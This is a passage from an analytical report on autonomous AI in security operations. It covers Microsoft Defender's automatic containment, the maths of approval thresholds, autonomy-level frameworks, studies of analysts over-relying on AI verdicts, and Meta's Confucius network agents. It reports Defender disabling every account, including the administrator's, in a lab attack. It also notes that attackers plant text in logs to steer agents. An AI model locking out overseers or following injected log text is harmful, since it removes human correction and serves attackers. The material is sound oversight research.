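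Dotterrer and colleagues do not say how often a person should check the agent's actions. The penalties in CAGE 2 suggest that this should depend on the action. Analysing a machine harms nobody, so a person need not approve it. A needless restoration interrupts someone's work, and an agent that restores machines 86 times in 100 steps would leave an analyst no time to judge each restoration. A company could limit restorations per hour, as AWS did for failover, and have the agent ask for permission once it reaches the limit.

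## Microsoft Defender: containing an attack before a person has reviewed it

Microsoft Defender, a suite of security products, already disables accounts and isolates computers at real companies without human approval, while trained agents still mostly defend simulated networks. Two of its functions can act on their own. Automated investigation examines an alert and removes what it classifies as malicious, such as an infected file. Microsoft compares it to a virtual analyst who works around the clock. Automatic attack disruption responds to an attack in progress by restricting the accounts and machines the attacker is using.

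### Signals from several products

Microsoft says attack disruption combines signals from computers, user accounts, email, documents and cloud applications into a single incident, whereas a simple security tool acts on one sign of trouble, such as a connection to a known hostile address. For example, an employee might open an odd attachment, sign in from a new place ten minutes later, and then start copying files to a server. Each event could be innocent, but the sequence is much more suspicious. The software then identifies which accounts and machines the attacker controls and chooses a response.

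Microsoft uses several kinds of model for this analysis, including neural networks, small language models, and graph models that can represent links between accounts and machines. It trains them on Defender data, its own research on attackers, and past incidents at customers. It tests new detectors in an audit mode, then releases them in stages.

What Defender can detect and do also depends on which products the customer has installed. Microsoft explains that customers without the product that monitors cloud applications do not get detections that need its signals. Defender cannot contain a computer automatically unless the customer has deployed the product that protects computers.

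### What it can cut off

| Action | Effect | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a device | Other computers running Defender refuse to exchange traffic with it | Its traffic with machines that Defender does not protect |
| Isolate a device | Most of the computer's own traffic stops | Its connection to security services |
| Contain a user | Protected computers restrict the account's sign-ins, file access and connections | The account stays enabled elsewhere |
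| Disable a user | The company's directory suspends the account | Other accounts on the same computer |

Automatic isolation is the newest of these, and Microsoft began a public trial of it in May 2026. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, it is meant for employees' workstations and ends by itself after a set time, although an analyst can end it sooner. The time limit reduces the harm from a mistaken isolation that nobody notices, but it could also reconnect an intruder if nobody has cleaned the machine by then.

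Some servers, such as DNS servers and domain controllers (which check Windows sign-ins), are too important to cut off from the network. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* describes how Defender instead blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic, so that these servers can keep working.

A related function, predictive shielding, restricts accounts and computers that the attacker has not yet reached. Microsoft says the function picks likely targets from their exposure, the attacker's behaviour and the layout of the organisation. Microsoft (2026) describes a ransomware attack on a large educational institution in which the attacker tried to misuse Group Policy, the Windows system for sending settings to many computers at once. Defender protected 700 devices against the malicious settings before the ransomware arrived. Blocking one kind of settings change disrupts much less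 work than isolating 700 devices, so it is a better choice for computers that may never be attacked.

### An approval setting that does not cover containment

Administrators sort computers into groups and choose an automation level for each. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists five levels.

| Level | What automated investigation may do |
|---|---|
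| Full | Repair threats without approval |
| Semi, core folders | Repair without approval, except in core system folders |
| Semi, non-temporary folders | Repair without approval only in temporary and download folders |
| Semi, all folders | Investigate, but ask before every repair |
| No automated response | Nothing |

Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* recommends full automation. Customers of Defender for Business cannot choose anything else.

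Microsoft states that attack disruption does not need approval at the semi-automatic levels, so Defender can cut off a computer before anyone approves it. Only the last level exempts a group of computers from attack disruption, and it also stops automated investigation for them. A security team that picks "Semi, all folders" might reasonably believe it is in the loop for containment when it is on the loop at best.

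Administrators can also exempt individual accounts and network addresses, though Microsoft recommends few exemptions. To switch off attack disruption entirely, they have to open a support case with Microsoft, which advises against doing so. With it off, they would still receive alerts, and analysts could isolate computers by hand. Microsoft's instructions do not describe a setting in which attack disruption proposes a containment and waits for a person to approve it.

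Customers' own automation can also interfere with containment. Some companies run a script that regularly checks that every current employee has an active account. Microsoft warns that such a script could re-enable an account that Defender has disabled, which would give the attacker access again.

### Finding and undoing an action

When Defender disrupts an attack, it adds a tag and a yellow banner to the incident's page and marks the affected accounts and computers. Microsoft also describes an Action center that lists past actions and an Activities tab that shows whether each one is still in force. The Activities tab is useful when a restriction can expire, because the analyst cannot tell whether an account is still contained from a record that Defender contained it.

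To undo an action, an analyst selects the account or computer and enables or releases it. Microsoft advises finishing the investigation first, because an early release could let the attacker continue. According to Microsoft's *Manage automated investigations*, analysts can also reverse repairs made by automated investigations.

Isolation can be harder to reverse in some networks. Microsoft warns that isolated computers might not recover in companies that send web traffic through a proxy (an intermediate server), and it recommends selective isolation there. If an isolated Windows computer stops responding, an administrator can download a script to force its release. Someone presumably has to run the script at the machine itself, since the network connection is gone. Microsoft wrote these warnings for manual isolation, but automatic isolation uses the same command.

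One log records each connection that Defender blocks because of a containment, while a separate table records the decision to contain. Searching only the log could also mislead an analyst, who would see blocked connections on many computers but not the decision that caused them.

*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, studies how automatic containment can disrupt a company. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) recounts a real incident that Enriquez saw in spring 2025, after an employee had entered a password on a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted sign-ins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise that Defender had done this, so they mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack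 and called in the security leadership. The containment was correct, but the team spent part of its emergency response investigating its own defences.

### Microsoft's figures

Microsoft says its containment actions have a precision of at least 99%, based on data from real customers. Precision is the share of actions that hit a genuine attack, so at most one containment in a hundred would be wrong. Microsoft decides which attacks were genuine by combining expert judgement with machine learning and the same kind of correlation that Defender uses, so the measurement is not fully independent of the system it measures. Precision also doesn't count attacks that Defender missed.

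Microsoft also published the case of QNET, a direct-selling company, where Defender isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first serious alert. It spent 102 of those seconds correlating the alerts and choosing an action. No analyst took part, and Microsoft saw no malicious activity afterwards. The 128 seconds are measured from detection, when malicious code was already running. Microsoft gives two times for when the user opened the file, before 9:22 and about 9:23, so it is unclear how long the attacker had before detection.

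Microsoft reports that Defender blocked about 97% of the attempted encryption in the ransomware case. A vendor chooses which successes to publish, so neither case can show how often Defender acts wrongly. Enriquez's work is independent, but he examined whether Defender could cause disruption, not how often it acts wrongly in ordinary use.

### Five right and ten wrong

A detector can look very accurate and still be wrong most of the times it acts. Suppose a company has 10,000 user sessions a day, of which 5 are hostile. Its detector catches 95% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If the software contains every session it flags, the daily result is:

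- correct containments: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75, or about 5
- wrongful containments: 9,995 × 0.001 = 9.995, or about 10
- share that are correct: 4.75 ÷ 14.745, or about 32%

This is the base-rate problem. Harmless sessions outnumber hostile ones by about 2,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate on harmless sessions produces more false alarms than real ones. With one hostile session a day, about 9% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A precision figure averaged over all of Microsoft's customers may therefore overstate the precision at a company that attackers seldom target.

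To reach 99% precision in the first example, the detector could make only about one wrongful containment every three weeks. The share of harmless sessions it flags would have to fall from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 208,000.

Combining signals can achieve this if the signals are wrong in different cases. Suppose a second detector is just as accurate, and the software acts only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, the software makes about 4.5 correct containments a day and 0.01 wrongful ones, a precision of 99.8%. But a technician's unusual maintenance work may trigger both detectors. If the second also flags 10% of the harmless sessions that the first flagged, there is about one wrongful containment a day, and precision drops to 82%.

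Ghanem proposes measuring this kind of dependence by dividing the checker's failure rate on the first system's mistakes by its failure rate on mistakes from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means the two systems fail independently. In the example, the second detector fails on 10% of the first one's mistakes but on 0.1% of harmless sessions in general, so the equivalent ratio is 100.

### When acting without approval pays

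Even a detector that is usually wrong may be worth acting on if mistakes are cheap. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *H* the harm avoided by acting now instead of waiting for approval, and *C* the cost of a wrongful action until someone reverses it. Acting without approval pays when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

This is the same as requiring *p* to be greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*).

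Suppose waiting for approval lets an attacker do $300 of extra damage on average, and a wrongly isolated laptop costs the company $100 an hour in lost work. The detector in the first example is right 32% of the time.

| Time until release | Cost of a mistake | Probability needed | Decision at 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $400 | 57% | Ask first |
| 30 minutes | $50 | 14% | Act |

In the second row, faster release reduces the disruption from the detector's mistakes enough to make them acceptable, even though the detector is no better. A company could therefore gain as much from staffing a phone line for people who lose access as from improving the detector.

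*H* covers only the damage done during the wait, not the whole attack. If an analyst always answers within two minutes, the wait might cost only $20. If a mistake costs $50, the probability of a real attack would then need to be at least 71% for the software to act alone, so it should ask the analyst.

Sasha Slankamenac, an AI architect at the consultancy Dariel, told IT-Online that company leaders might accept that one or two percent of automatic actions will be wrong. By the rule above, a 2% error rate is acceptable unless a mistake does more than 49 times the harm that a correct action prevents. The acceptable rate could be far higher for a laptop and might be lower for a server that runs a hospital's patient records. Slankamenac, too, would give software less authority as the consequences grow.

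The rule depends on the detector being well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the alerts it scores at 90% turn out to be attacks. Suppose only 10% of them do, and that waiting during an attack costs $300 while acting by mistake costs $50. Based on the reported score, acting has an expected benefit of $270 and an expected cost of $5, so it looks worthwhile. In fact the expected benefit is $30 and the expected cost is $45, so the company loses $15 on average each time it follows the rule.

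A detector that is well calibrated on past incidents may become poorly calibrated once an attacker learns what raises its score. A company can check calibration by comparing scores with the results of later investigations, but those past cases may not include attacks designed to trigger a response.

The rule also applies to one action at a time and leaves out any harm from correct containment, which can still disrupt a team, as the 2025 incident shows. Wrongful actions can also become more harmful as they accumulate. Losing one administrator's account is an inconvenience, but losing every administrator's account at once may leave nobody able to repair the mistake.

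### A maximum level for each action

Companies will rarely know these quantities precisely. Ghanem offers a rougher method that sets a maximum level of autonomy for each class of action. At L0 people do the work, and at L1 the software only advises. A person is in the loop at L2, on the loop at L3, and out of the loop at L4.

The maximum depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how easily people can reverse it, how urgent the action is, whether an independent check exists, and how far an attacker can influence the inputs.

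| Maximum | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | Fast automatic reversal, little harm, a good independent check and little attacker influence | Removing duplicate alerts |
| L3 | Too urgent for review, and either easy to reverse or independently checked; or all but one of the L4 conditions | Blocking an address for a limited time |
| L2 | Serious harm or difficult reversal, with enough time for an informed review | Isolating a production system that has no automatic way back |
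| L1 | A poor independent check, together with serious harm or attacker influence | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |
| People only | Changes to the arrangement itself | Widening the software's limits or retraining its detection model |

In the decision rule, harm and reversibility determine *C*, urgency determines *H*, and the last two properties indicate how far to trust *p*.

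Ghanem allows L3 for isolating a production machine only if the organisation has tested automatic restoration. Otherwise the maximum is L2, and the reviewer should form a judgement before seeing the software's recommendation. By this standard, a company with a web proxy should practise releasing an isolated computer on its own network before it lets Defender isolate computers automatically, even though Microsoft says customers can reverse every action.

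Disabling an account is harder to assign to a level. It is urgent and usually reversible, which allows L3. But if the only evidence is a learned score that an attacker can influence, the conditions for L1 also apply. Ghanem does not specify which row takes precedence. L1 is safer against manipulation, but it loses the speed that attack disruption is meant to provide.

His rule for retraining is also hard to apply to a product like this. He wants a named person at the organisation to approve each change to a detection model after an independent evaluation. Microsoft improves Defender's models continuously for all its customers, so in effect it makes that decision for them.

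The framework is untested, and it leaves each organisation to define "high" and "low". Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions, people who audit a sample of well-limited ones will catch more mistakes than people who approve every action. Researchers could check this, and he would be wrong if approvers caught just as many mistakes even as the volume grew.

### The dispute over speed

The case for acting first rests on the speed of current attacks. Robert Enderle, a technology consultant, told CSO Online that an attacker may already be encrypting files by the time an analyst sees a warning. SANS estimates, from other organisations' research, that AI attackers gain privileges and move between machines about 47 times as fast as people. At that rate, a step that takes a human attacker an hour would take about 77 seconds. Approval after ten minutes would come too late, and even the response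 at QNET might have been too slow. Because waiting for approval causes such delays, Slankamenac would require it only for decisions with serious consequences.

However, some attacks leave people time to decide, as CSET noted. SANS describes an incident in which an attacking agent issued about 20,000 commands but took four days to go from first exploring the network to a full attack. The argument for speed is strongest when an attacker is about to spread or to destroy data.

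The opposing argument is that an attacker can use Defender to lock an organisation out of its own accounts. In Enriquez's laboratory network, a simulated attack led Defender to disable all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's. One small laboratory does not show how likely this is in a large company, but the result undermines the claim that customers can reverse any action, because an administrator must be able to sign in to reverse one.

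Johannes Ullrich, the dean of research at SANS, considers automatic isolation most important for understaffed security teams. He also warns that attackers could use an unconfigured system to lock out administrators and delay the response. Understaffed teams may also have the least time to configure the system safely.

Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. Microsoft recommends leaving attack disruption on and exempting particular accounts, devices or addresses where necessary. An exempt emergency administrator account would work much like out-of-band access to a router, because it would still work after the automation had locked out everyone else. However, Defender would not automatically contain that account if an attacker stole it. A company using such an account would have to keep its password offline and raise an alarm whenever anyone used it.

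Enriquez recommends safeguards based on users' privileges, along with system-wide limits. For example, a company could limit how many accounts the system disables each hour and prevent it from disabling the last working administrator account. If an attack involved fifty accounts, a limit of ten could let the intruder keep using some of the others, so the company would need an analyst on duty who could approve disabling more within minutes.

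## Security operations centres: how analysts work with AI assistants

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts spend much of each shift on triage, going through alerts to find the few that need a response. Many AI assistants for SOCs explain, search or recommend, but unlike Defender's automatic containment, they cannot contain an attack themselves. An analyst decides what to do, and she may still decide badly if she accepts wrong advice or has too many decisions to make.

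### Explanations more often than verdicts

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied how 45 analysts used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 during real investigations. According to SC Magazine UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs*, the analysts worked at centres in Ireland and Canada for eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' networks. Between May 2023 and March 2024, they sent 3,090 queries that GPT-4 could answer meaningfully.

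About 31% of the queries concerned commands. Typically, an analyst pasted in a line of code from an alert and asked what it did. Another 22% asked GPT-4 to write or improve text such as incident reports, and 11% concerned scripts and other code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Of the 950 queries about commands, 3% asked for a verdict, and all of those came from seven analysts.

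Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decision themselves, but the study's set-up suggests another explanation. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and company policy kept confidential data out of the queries. It could explain a command but could not check whether a technician had run it on purpose, so analysts may have avoided asking for a verdict because GPT-4 lacked the information to give a reliable one. Its explanations can also influence an analyst's decision, since GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour when it explained a command.

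Use of GPT-4 was voluntary and uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were in the lowest-use group. The researchers did not measure speed or accuracy, although *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites their work as evidence of a lower workload. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that ran the study with eSentire, plans a follow-up using two years of data and analysts' accounts of their experience.

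Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC staff from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. False alarms are the usual complaint in a SOC, but these staff expected missed attacks to become the bigger worry as colleagues delegated more to the models. The interviewers had put over-reliance on a list of five risks to discuss, so it is unclear how many staff would have raised it unprompted.

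### A trial with planted mistakes

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured how often analysts miss attacks. Bono works at Microsoft and tested the company's own agent, which classifies emails that employees have reported as possible phishing. He recruited 167 outside analysts and had each classify 25 emails as malicious or not. Of these analysts, 52 worked without the agent, 56 saw its verdicts and reasons, and 59 did not know about the agent but received emails it had sorted, with the suspicious ones first.

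The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted mistakes. Each queue contained one harmless email with a malicious verdict and one malicious email with a harmless verdict, each with a plausible reason. He told the group that saw the verdicts that the agent was usually right in 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless ones.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts' error | Saw the verdict | Worked without the agent |
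|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Missed the attack | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, wrong | Raised a false alarm | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | Raised a false alarm | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrong | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts checked suspicious emails carefully and spent 53% longer on malicious ones. But when the agent wrongly cleared an email, they missed the attack almost three times as often as analysts working alone.

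Microsoft's product closes the emails it considers harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono supports this, arguing that a review adds little protection because analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway. His own results weaken that argument, because analysts still caught 54% of the planted misses. Suppose the agent clears 1,000 emails and 50 of them are attacks, in line with the accuracy Bono gave. If the software closes them all, all 50 attacks get through. Analysts who see the agent's verdicts would miss 23 and raise about 133 false alarms, while analysts without the agent would miss only 8 or 9 but raise more than 330. Time is a better argument for closing the emails automatically, because reviewing them would take over 33 hours even at two minutes each.

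In the trial's headline result, analysts working with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute of work. About 83% of that gain came from time saved by skipping emails the agent had cleared. The 6.5-fold gain assumes an agent that makes no mistakes, and it fell to about 3 times with a less accurate agent and more attacks in the queue. If the agent catches 80% of attacks and analysts confirm 88% of those, together they find 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for analysts working alone. This difference was not statistically significant, but the trial may have been too small to detect a real loss.

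An AI assistant's effect on speed can also depend on the analyst's experience. *From Hype to ROI* summarises another randomised trial, in which analysts with a language model worked 22 to 26% faster, but experts were about 26% slower on one response task.

### What makes analysts check

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The effect was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other studies used paid online workers, who had little reason to check anything. Bono's trial is a reason not to rely on this pattern, because his participants were professionals whose pay depended partly on accuracy.

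In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

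*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of explaining a recommendation. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation. A "what if" explanation stated what would change the recommendation, for example that the alert would get a lower priority if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats.

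| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| "What if" | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar, with a reason on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The last combination seems the best compromise, though each percentage comes from only 96 decisions. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether any of them was better than none. Rajhans works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks.

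### An assistant inside a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant meant to take over the repetitive work of gathering evidence and drafting reports, leaving the decision to analysts. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's SOC for 14 months and built the assistant around the team's existing routine. Given a ticket, it searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the device and its user, and drafts a report. It can only read data. The report presents evidence in the form an analyst would use, and a later version added screenshots of each lookup. The researchers think analysts used the assistant mainly because its work was easy to check.

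Experienced analysts could use the assistant during the last four months of the study. They reused its output in the closing report in more than 90% of cases. The researchers estimate that the heaviest users saved 30 to 50% of their time, but this is uncertain because they compared measured times with analysts' own estimates of how long manual work would take. The reuse rate is also hard to interpret, because an analyst who checked every line and one who checked nothing would both reuse a good report. Planting mistakes in the assistant's output would have helped the researchers tell them apart.

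In Bono and Rajhans's experiments, people could not change the software that helped them. At the university, analysts could also rewrite the assistant's instructions, for example to make it search internal logs before looking up outside addresses. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts who did more of this rewriting became more comfortable trusting the output. This trust is useful if it came from learning where the assistant fails, but it may have come from having helped to make the assistant, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

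Evidence from working SOCs is still scarce. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies of software that filters, ranks, links or explains alerts. Only a few had evidence from real operations, and the others relied on public datasets, simulations or limited data. Within the field evidence, the reviewers put the eSentire study in a separate class for vendor trials and papers without peer review.

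### How much companies say they allow

Strike48, a security start-up with a commercial interest in AI agents, polled 534 security and IT leaders in Britain, Canada and the United States for its report *The State of Agentic Security H2 2026*. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 74% said they had deployed agents in their security operations centre.

| What agents may do | Share of teams |
|---|---|
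| Act with high or full autonomy | 30% |
| Act within defined boundaries | 23% |
| Nothing until a person approves or carries out the action | 47% |

The last group combines teams in which people approve actions with teams in which people carry them out, which takes more thought. The answers also describe what leaders believe, which may not match how their tools work. A manager who had set Defender to ask for approval before every repair might count the team in the last group, even though automatic containment runs regardless of that setting.

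Of the leaders, 57% said they would need proven accuracy in their own environment over time before trusting agents to act alone. Fewer wanted technical limits that an agent cannot exceed, rather than instructions not to exceed them (46%), or a reliable way to undo an agent's actions (40%).

ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* covers a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI, in which 23% of respondents wanted AI that investigates from start to finish on its own and 22% wanted the same with human approval. Respondents also reported that 55% of alerts are never investigated. If that is roughly right, the realistic alternative to an imperfect agent is often no review at all. This is a good argument for letting agents investigate more alerts, but a weaker one for letting them act, because an agent could wrongly disable someone's account, which ignoring an alert would not do.

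### Ten hours of review in one shift

Companies that require approval for every action need enough people to give it. Suppose an agent makes 200 proposals during an eight-hour shift, and an analyst needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take ten hours, so one analyst could not finish during the shift, even with no breaks or other duties. If she had four hours for approvals, she would have 72 seconds for each decision and would probably develop the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

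The average also understates her workload at the busiest times. If 40 proposals arrive during the first hour of an attack, she needs two hours to review them, and the most urgent may be near the end of the queue.

There are several remedies. The table uses invented but plausible figures to compare them, and assumes that 4 of the 200 proposals are wrong.

| Remedy | Review time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
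| Combine related proposals into 40 decisions of eight minutes each | 5 hours 20 minutes | One wrong approval permits several actions |
| Check a random fifth, at three minutes each | 2 hours | On average, 3.2 of the 4 mistakes go unchecked |
| Show the evidence, so that each check takes two minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | The analyst sees only what the agent selected |
| Add ten planted mistakes | 10 hours 30 minutes | The workload grows |

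Combining proposals works well when they belong to the same attack. If one intruder used five accounts, an analyst can understand the situation better by seeing them together than separately. But she should be able to reject the proposal for one account without rejecting the other four, or she may approve a mistake to avoid delaying the rest.

Sampling saves the most time. It suits actions that people can easily reverse, because the agent carries them out before anyone checks. In the example, there is about a 41% chance that the sample contains none of the four mistakes. Over many shifts, sampling would still give a fair estimate of how often the agent is wrong, provided the analysts recognise the mistakes they see.

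Seeing the agent's evidence helps analysts check its work better as well as faster, but that evidence must include what the agent failed to find. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested six triage systems on 1,247 alerts. In five of them, between 97 and 208 of the 225 investigations of real attacks included at least one search that returned nothing. Systems that reached a decision without retrieving any records tended to dismiss real attacks. An analyst who reads only "no suspicious activity found" cannot tell whether the agent searched the right records and found nothing, or never found the records. Listing each search with its number of results would show which happened. For a few high-risk actions, Ghanem's rule that analysts decide before seeing the agent's recommendation would also reduce over-reliance, though it saves no time.

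Planted mistakes help measure how well analysts catch errors, because real attacks are so rare that analysts otherwise get little feedback. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large organisation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts corresponded to real attacks. At that rate, an analyst who reviews 200 alerts a shift would see one real attack every 50 shifts on average. Ten planted mistakes are too few to judge an individual, since an analyst who misses five could plausibly have a true miss rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. A SOC should therefore pool the results over several weeks and use them to redesign the review process rather than to rank staff.

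The remedies can also be combined. Suppose 50 of the 200 proposals would be hard to reverse. The analyst checks all 50, a fifth of the other 150, and ten planted mistakes. If good evidence keeps each check to two minutes, these 90 checks take three hours.

### Four roles for software and one for people

Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, suggest choosing the software's role separately for each task. They divide the work of a security operations centre into 29 functions, classify each by how much deliberate thought, attention and coordination it needs, and then define four kinds of agent on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. The paper appears in the proceedings of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

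| Agent | Level | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 1–2 | Summarises and recommends, but never acts alone |
| Auto-Pilot | 2–3 | Carries out predefined actions in stable, routine conditions |
| Companion | 3–4 | Works through complex problems together with an analyst |
| Operator | 4 and above | Decides and acts under limited delegation, for example to contain an attack |

"Operator" here means software, not the person responsible for the network. In these terms, GPT-4 at eSentire was an Assistant, and Defender's attack disruption comes close to an Operator. Full automation suits functions that are quick, undemanding and suitable for one person, and few of the 29 functions met all three conditions.

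Yaich and colleagues would add a thirtieth function for supervising the agents. Junior analysts would review and approve proposals for triage and containment. More experienced analysts would adjust the response strategy, and the most senior would decide which agents the SOC uses and what limits they have. With supervision as a separate function, a manager can schedule hours for it. In many companies, the ten hours of review would otherwise be added to people's existing work.

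The proposal gives the most repetitive checking to the least experienced people, who in Rajhans's experiment were also the most inclined to trust fluent explanations. The agents do not exist yet, and the framework has not been tested in a SOC. The proposal cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Adding a reviewer therefore does not guarantee better decisions. In Bono's trial, the agent was right about every malicious email in the original collection, but analysts rejected 12% of its correct warnings.

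### Read-only access and approval gates

Giving an agent fewer powers can reduce the number of approvals it needs. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) presents a "query broker" for agents that search security logs. The agent plans a search but cannot run it. Separate software checks the plan against approved templates and the company's policies, limits how long the search can run and how many rows it can return, and runs it through a read-only connection. A person must approve sensitive searches, and the broker records each step.

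Even a read-only search can do harm. A broad one can run up a large bill or expose private data, and an agent may misinterpret the results. Attackers can also get their own text into the logs by putting it in file names, email subjects and commands. De La Cruz and colleagues warn that the agent must treat such text as evidence and never as instructions. The broker can block a search that is too broad, but an analyst has to notice when the agent draws a false conclusion.

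They also have a review board decide whether the system may move from a prototype to shadow mode, where it processes real data without affecting the work, and then to limited production. This lets a SOC measure accuracy in its own environment before it relies on the agent, which is what most leaders in Strike48's poll asked for. The design has not yet reached production, so its benefits are still unproven.

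### Junior analysts and practice

New analysts usually learn the job on simple alerts, which are also the easiest to give to an agent. In a September report by the vendor Swimlane, cited by Infosecurity Magazine, 24% of SOC analysts felt that AI had limited their ability to build skills, though this is self-reported. In Strike48's poll, 42% of leaders were retraining junior analysts to supervise agents, while 38% were moving them into investigation. Those moved into investigation will probably get more practice, because they have to work out what happened, while a supervisor can simply agree with the agent.

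Bainbridge argued that unused skills fade, but the best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of 19 experienced doctors before and after they began using AI in colonoscopies. The share of their examinations without AI that found an adenoma, a type of growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of performance did not fall significantly. In more established research on pilots, automation left manual skills largely intact but weakened abilities much like those needed for triage: following the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

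People can also learn from an assistant. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 non-experts tried to identify phishing emails or network intrusions with help from a language model. They made fewer errors with the model, and some of the improvement remained when they later worked alone. The study shows learning within an experiment, but it did not test what happens after a year of approving an agent's proposals. Novices also have more to learn from an assistant than experts do, and they have no existing skills to lose.

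*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that a company loses output when a worker does a task that AI could do better, but the worker gains skill that the company may need when the AI fails. A SOC could have each analyst triage one alert in ten by hand, without seeing the agent's verdict. An analyst who handles 200 alerts a shift would triage 20 this way, which would take an hour at three minutes each. The analysts' verdicts would also provide an independent check on the agent. If some of these alerts were planted attacks and analysts began to miss more of them, the manager would have direct evidence that their skills were fading.

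## Meta's Confucius: language models that plan network changes

Most AI assistants in security operations centres explain or recommend, and leave the rest of the work to an analyst. Meta also uses language models to plan work on its own network, through a framework called Confucius on which teams build applications for particular jobs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs*, which is, as far as they know, the first report of several language-model agents managing a network of this scale.

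### From a request to a graph of steps

An engineer tells Confucius what she wants to achieve, and the software turns her request into a workflow. Wang and colleagues model workflows as directed acyclic graphs, which are sets of steps joined by arrows. An arrow from one step to another means that the first must finish before the second can start. "Acyclic" means that the arrows never form a loop, so there is always an order in which all the steps can run.

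An invented example shows how this could work for an engineer who wants to take a router out of service for an upgrade.

| Step | What happens | Waits for |
|---|---|---|
| A | A tool reads the layout of the network | Nothing |
| B | A tool reads recent traffic measurements | Nothing |
| C | A tool calculates whether the other routers have room | A and B |
| D | The language model drafts the commands that move the traffic | C |
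| E | Separate software validates the draft | D |
| F | An engineer approves it | E |
| G | The management system applies the commands | F |
| H | A tool measures the traffic again | G |

Much of the work in this graph needs no language model, and Confucius relies on Meta's existing management tools. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, a survey by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), reports that Confucius's workflows reuse established procedures and that verification and validation come before any operation that may change the network.

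A graph also lets software check a plan before anything runs. In the example, every route to step G passes through validation and approval. If the model produced a graph with a shortcut from D to G, a simple program could detect it and reject the plan. The program would not catch a step with the wrong content, such as step B returning last week's traffic, because the graph would look the same. An acyclic graph has no arrow back from E to D, so if validation fails, the software has to start a new run or hand the problem to a person.

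Confucius uses retrieval-augmented generation as long-term memory. It searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the model's input. This gives the model facts not in its training data, but an outdated procedure in the store could lead to an outdated plan.

Wang and colleagues write that Confucius connects to Meta's existing network validation methods and has its own validation framework to prevent regressions, which are faults in something that used to work. For example, a new version of a language model might write better reports but start leaving out a step in router upgrades. Engineers can look for such faults by rerunning old requests and comparing the results.

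The framework also includes standard components for interaction between people and models. An application could use one to ask an engineer what she meant, or to wait for her approval. The point at which a person decides may therefore differ between applications.

### Two years and sixty applications

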